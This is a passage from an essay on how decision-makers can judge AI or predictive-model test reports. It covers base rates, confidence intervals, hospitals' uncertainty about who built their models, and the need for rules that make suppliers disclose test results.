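The director no longer has to worry about leakage or about how the supplier chose its best version. She still has to notice that only 1% of her own claims are fraudulent, so only about 8% of the flagged claims will be fraudulent. She should also see that a result of 27 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 97%. If she misses the first point, she may stop legitimate payments even though every number in the report is correct.

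A decision-maker could pass the test report to an adviser, but then the adviser would have to understand it. The other measures also need someone with that understanding. A hospital committee has to compare a licence's scope with what its doctors plan to do, and someone has to recount the flags when the figures on the screen are out of date. Not every hospital has such a person. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. A hospital that doesn't know who built its model is unlikely to have read the test report.

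Independent tests, licences, advisers and displays can therefore replace most, but not all, of the literacy that a universal mandate would aim to create, perhaps for 99 employees in 100. Educated users also depend on regulation, because even a director who understands testing can judge a system only from the supplier's brochure unless a rule requires the supplier to share its test counts or allow a silent trial.
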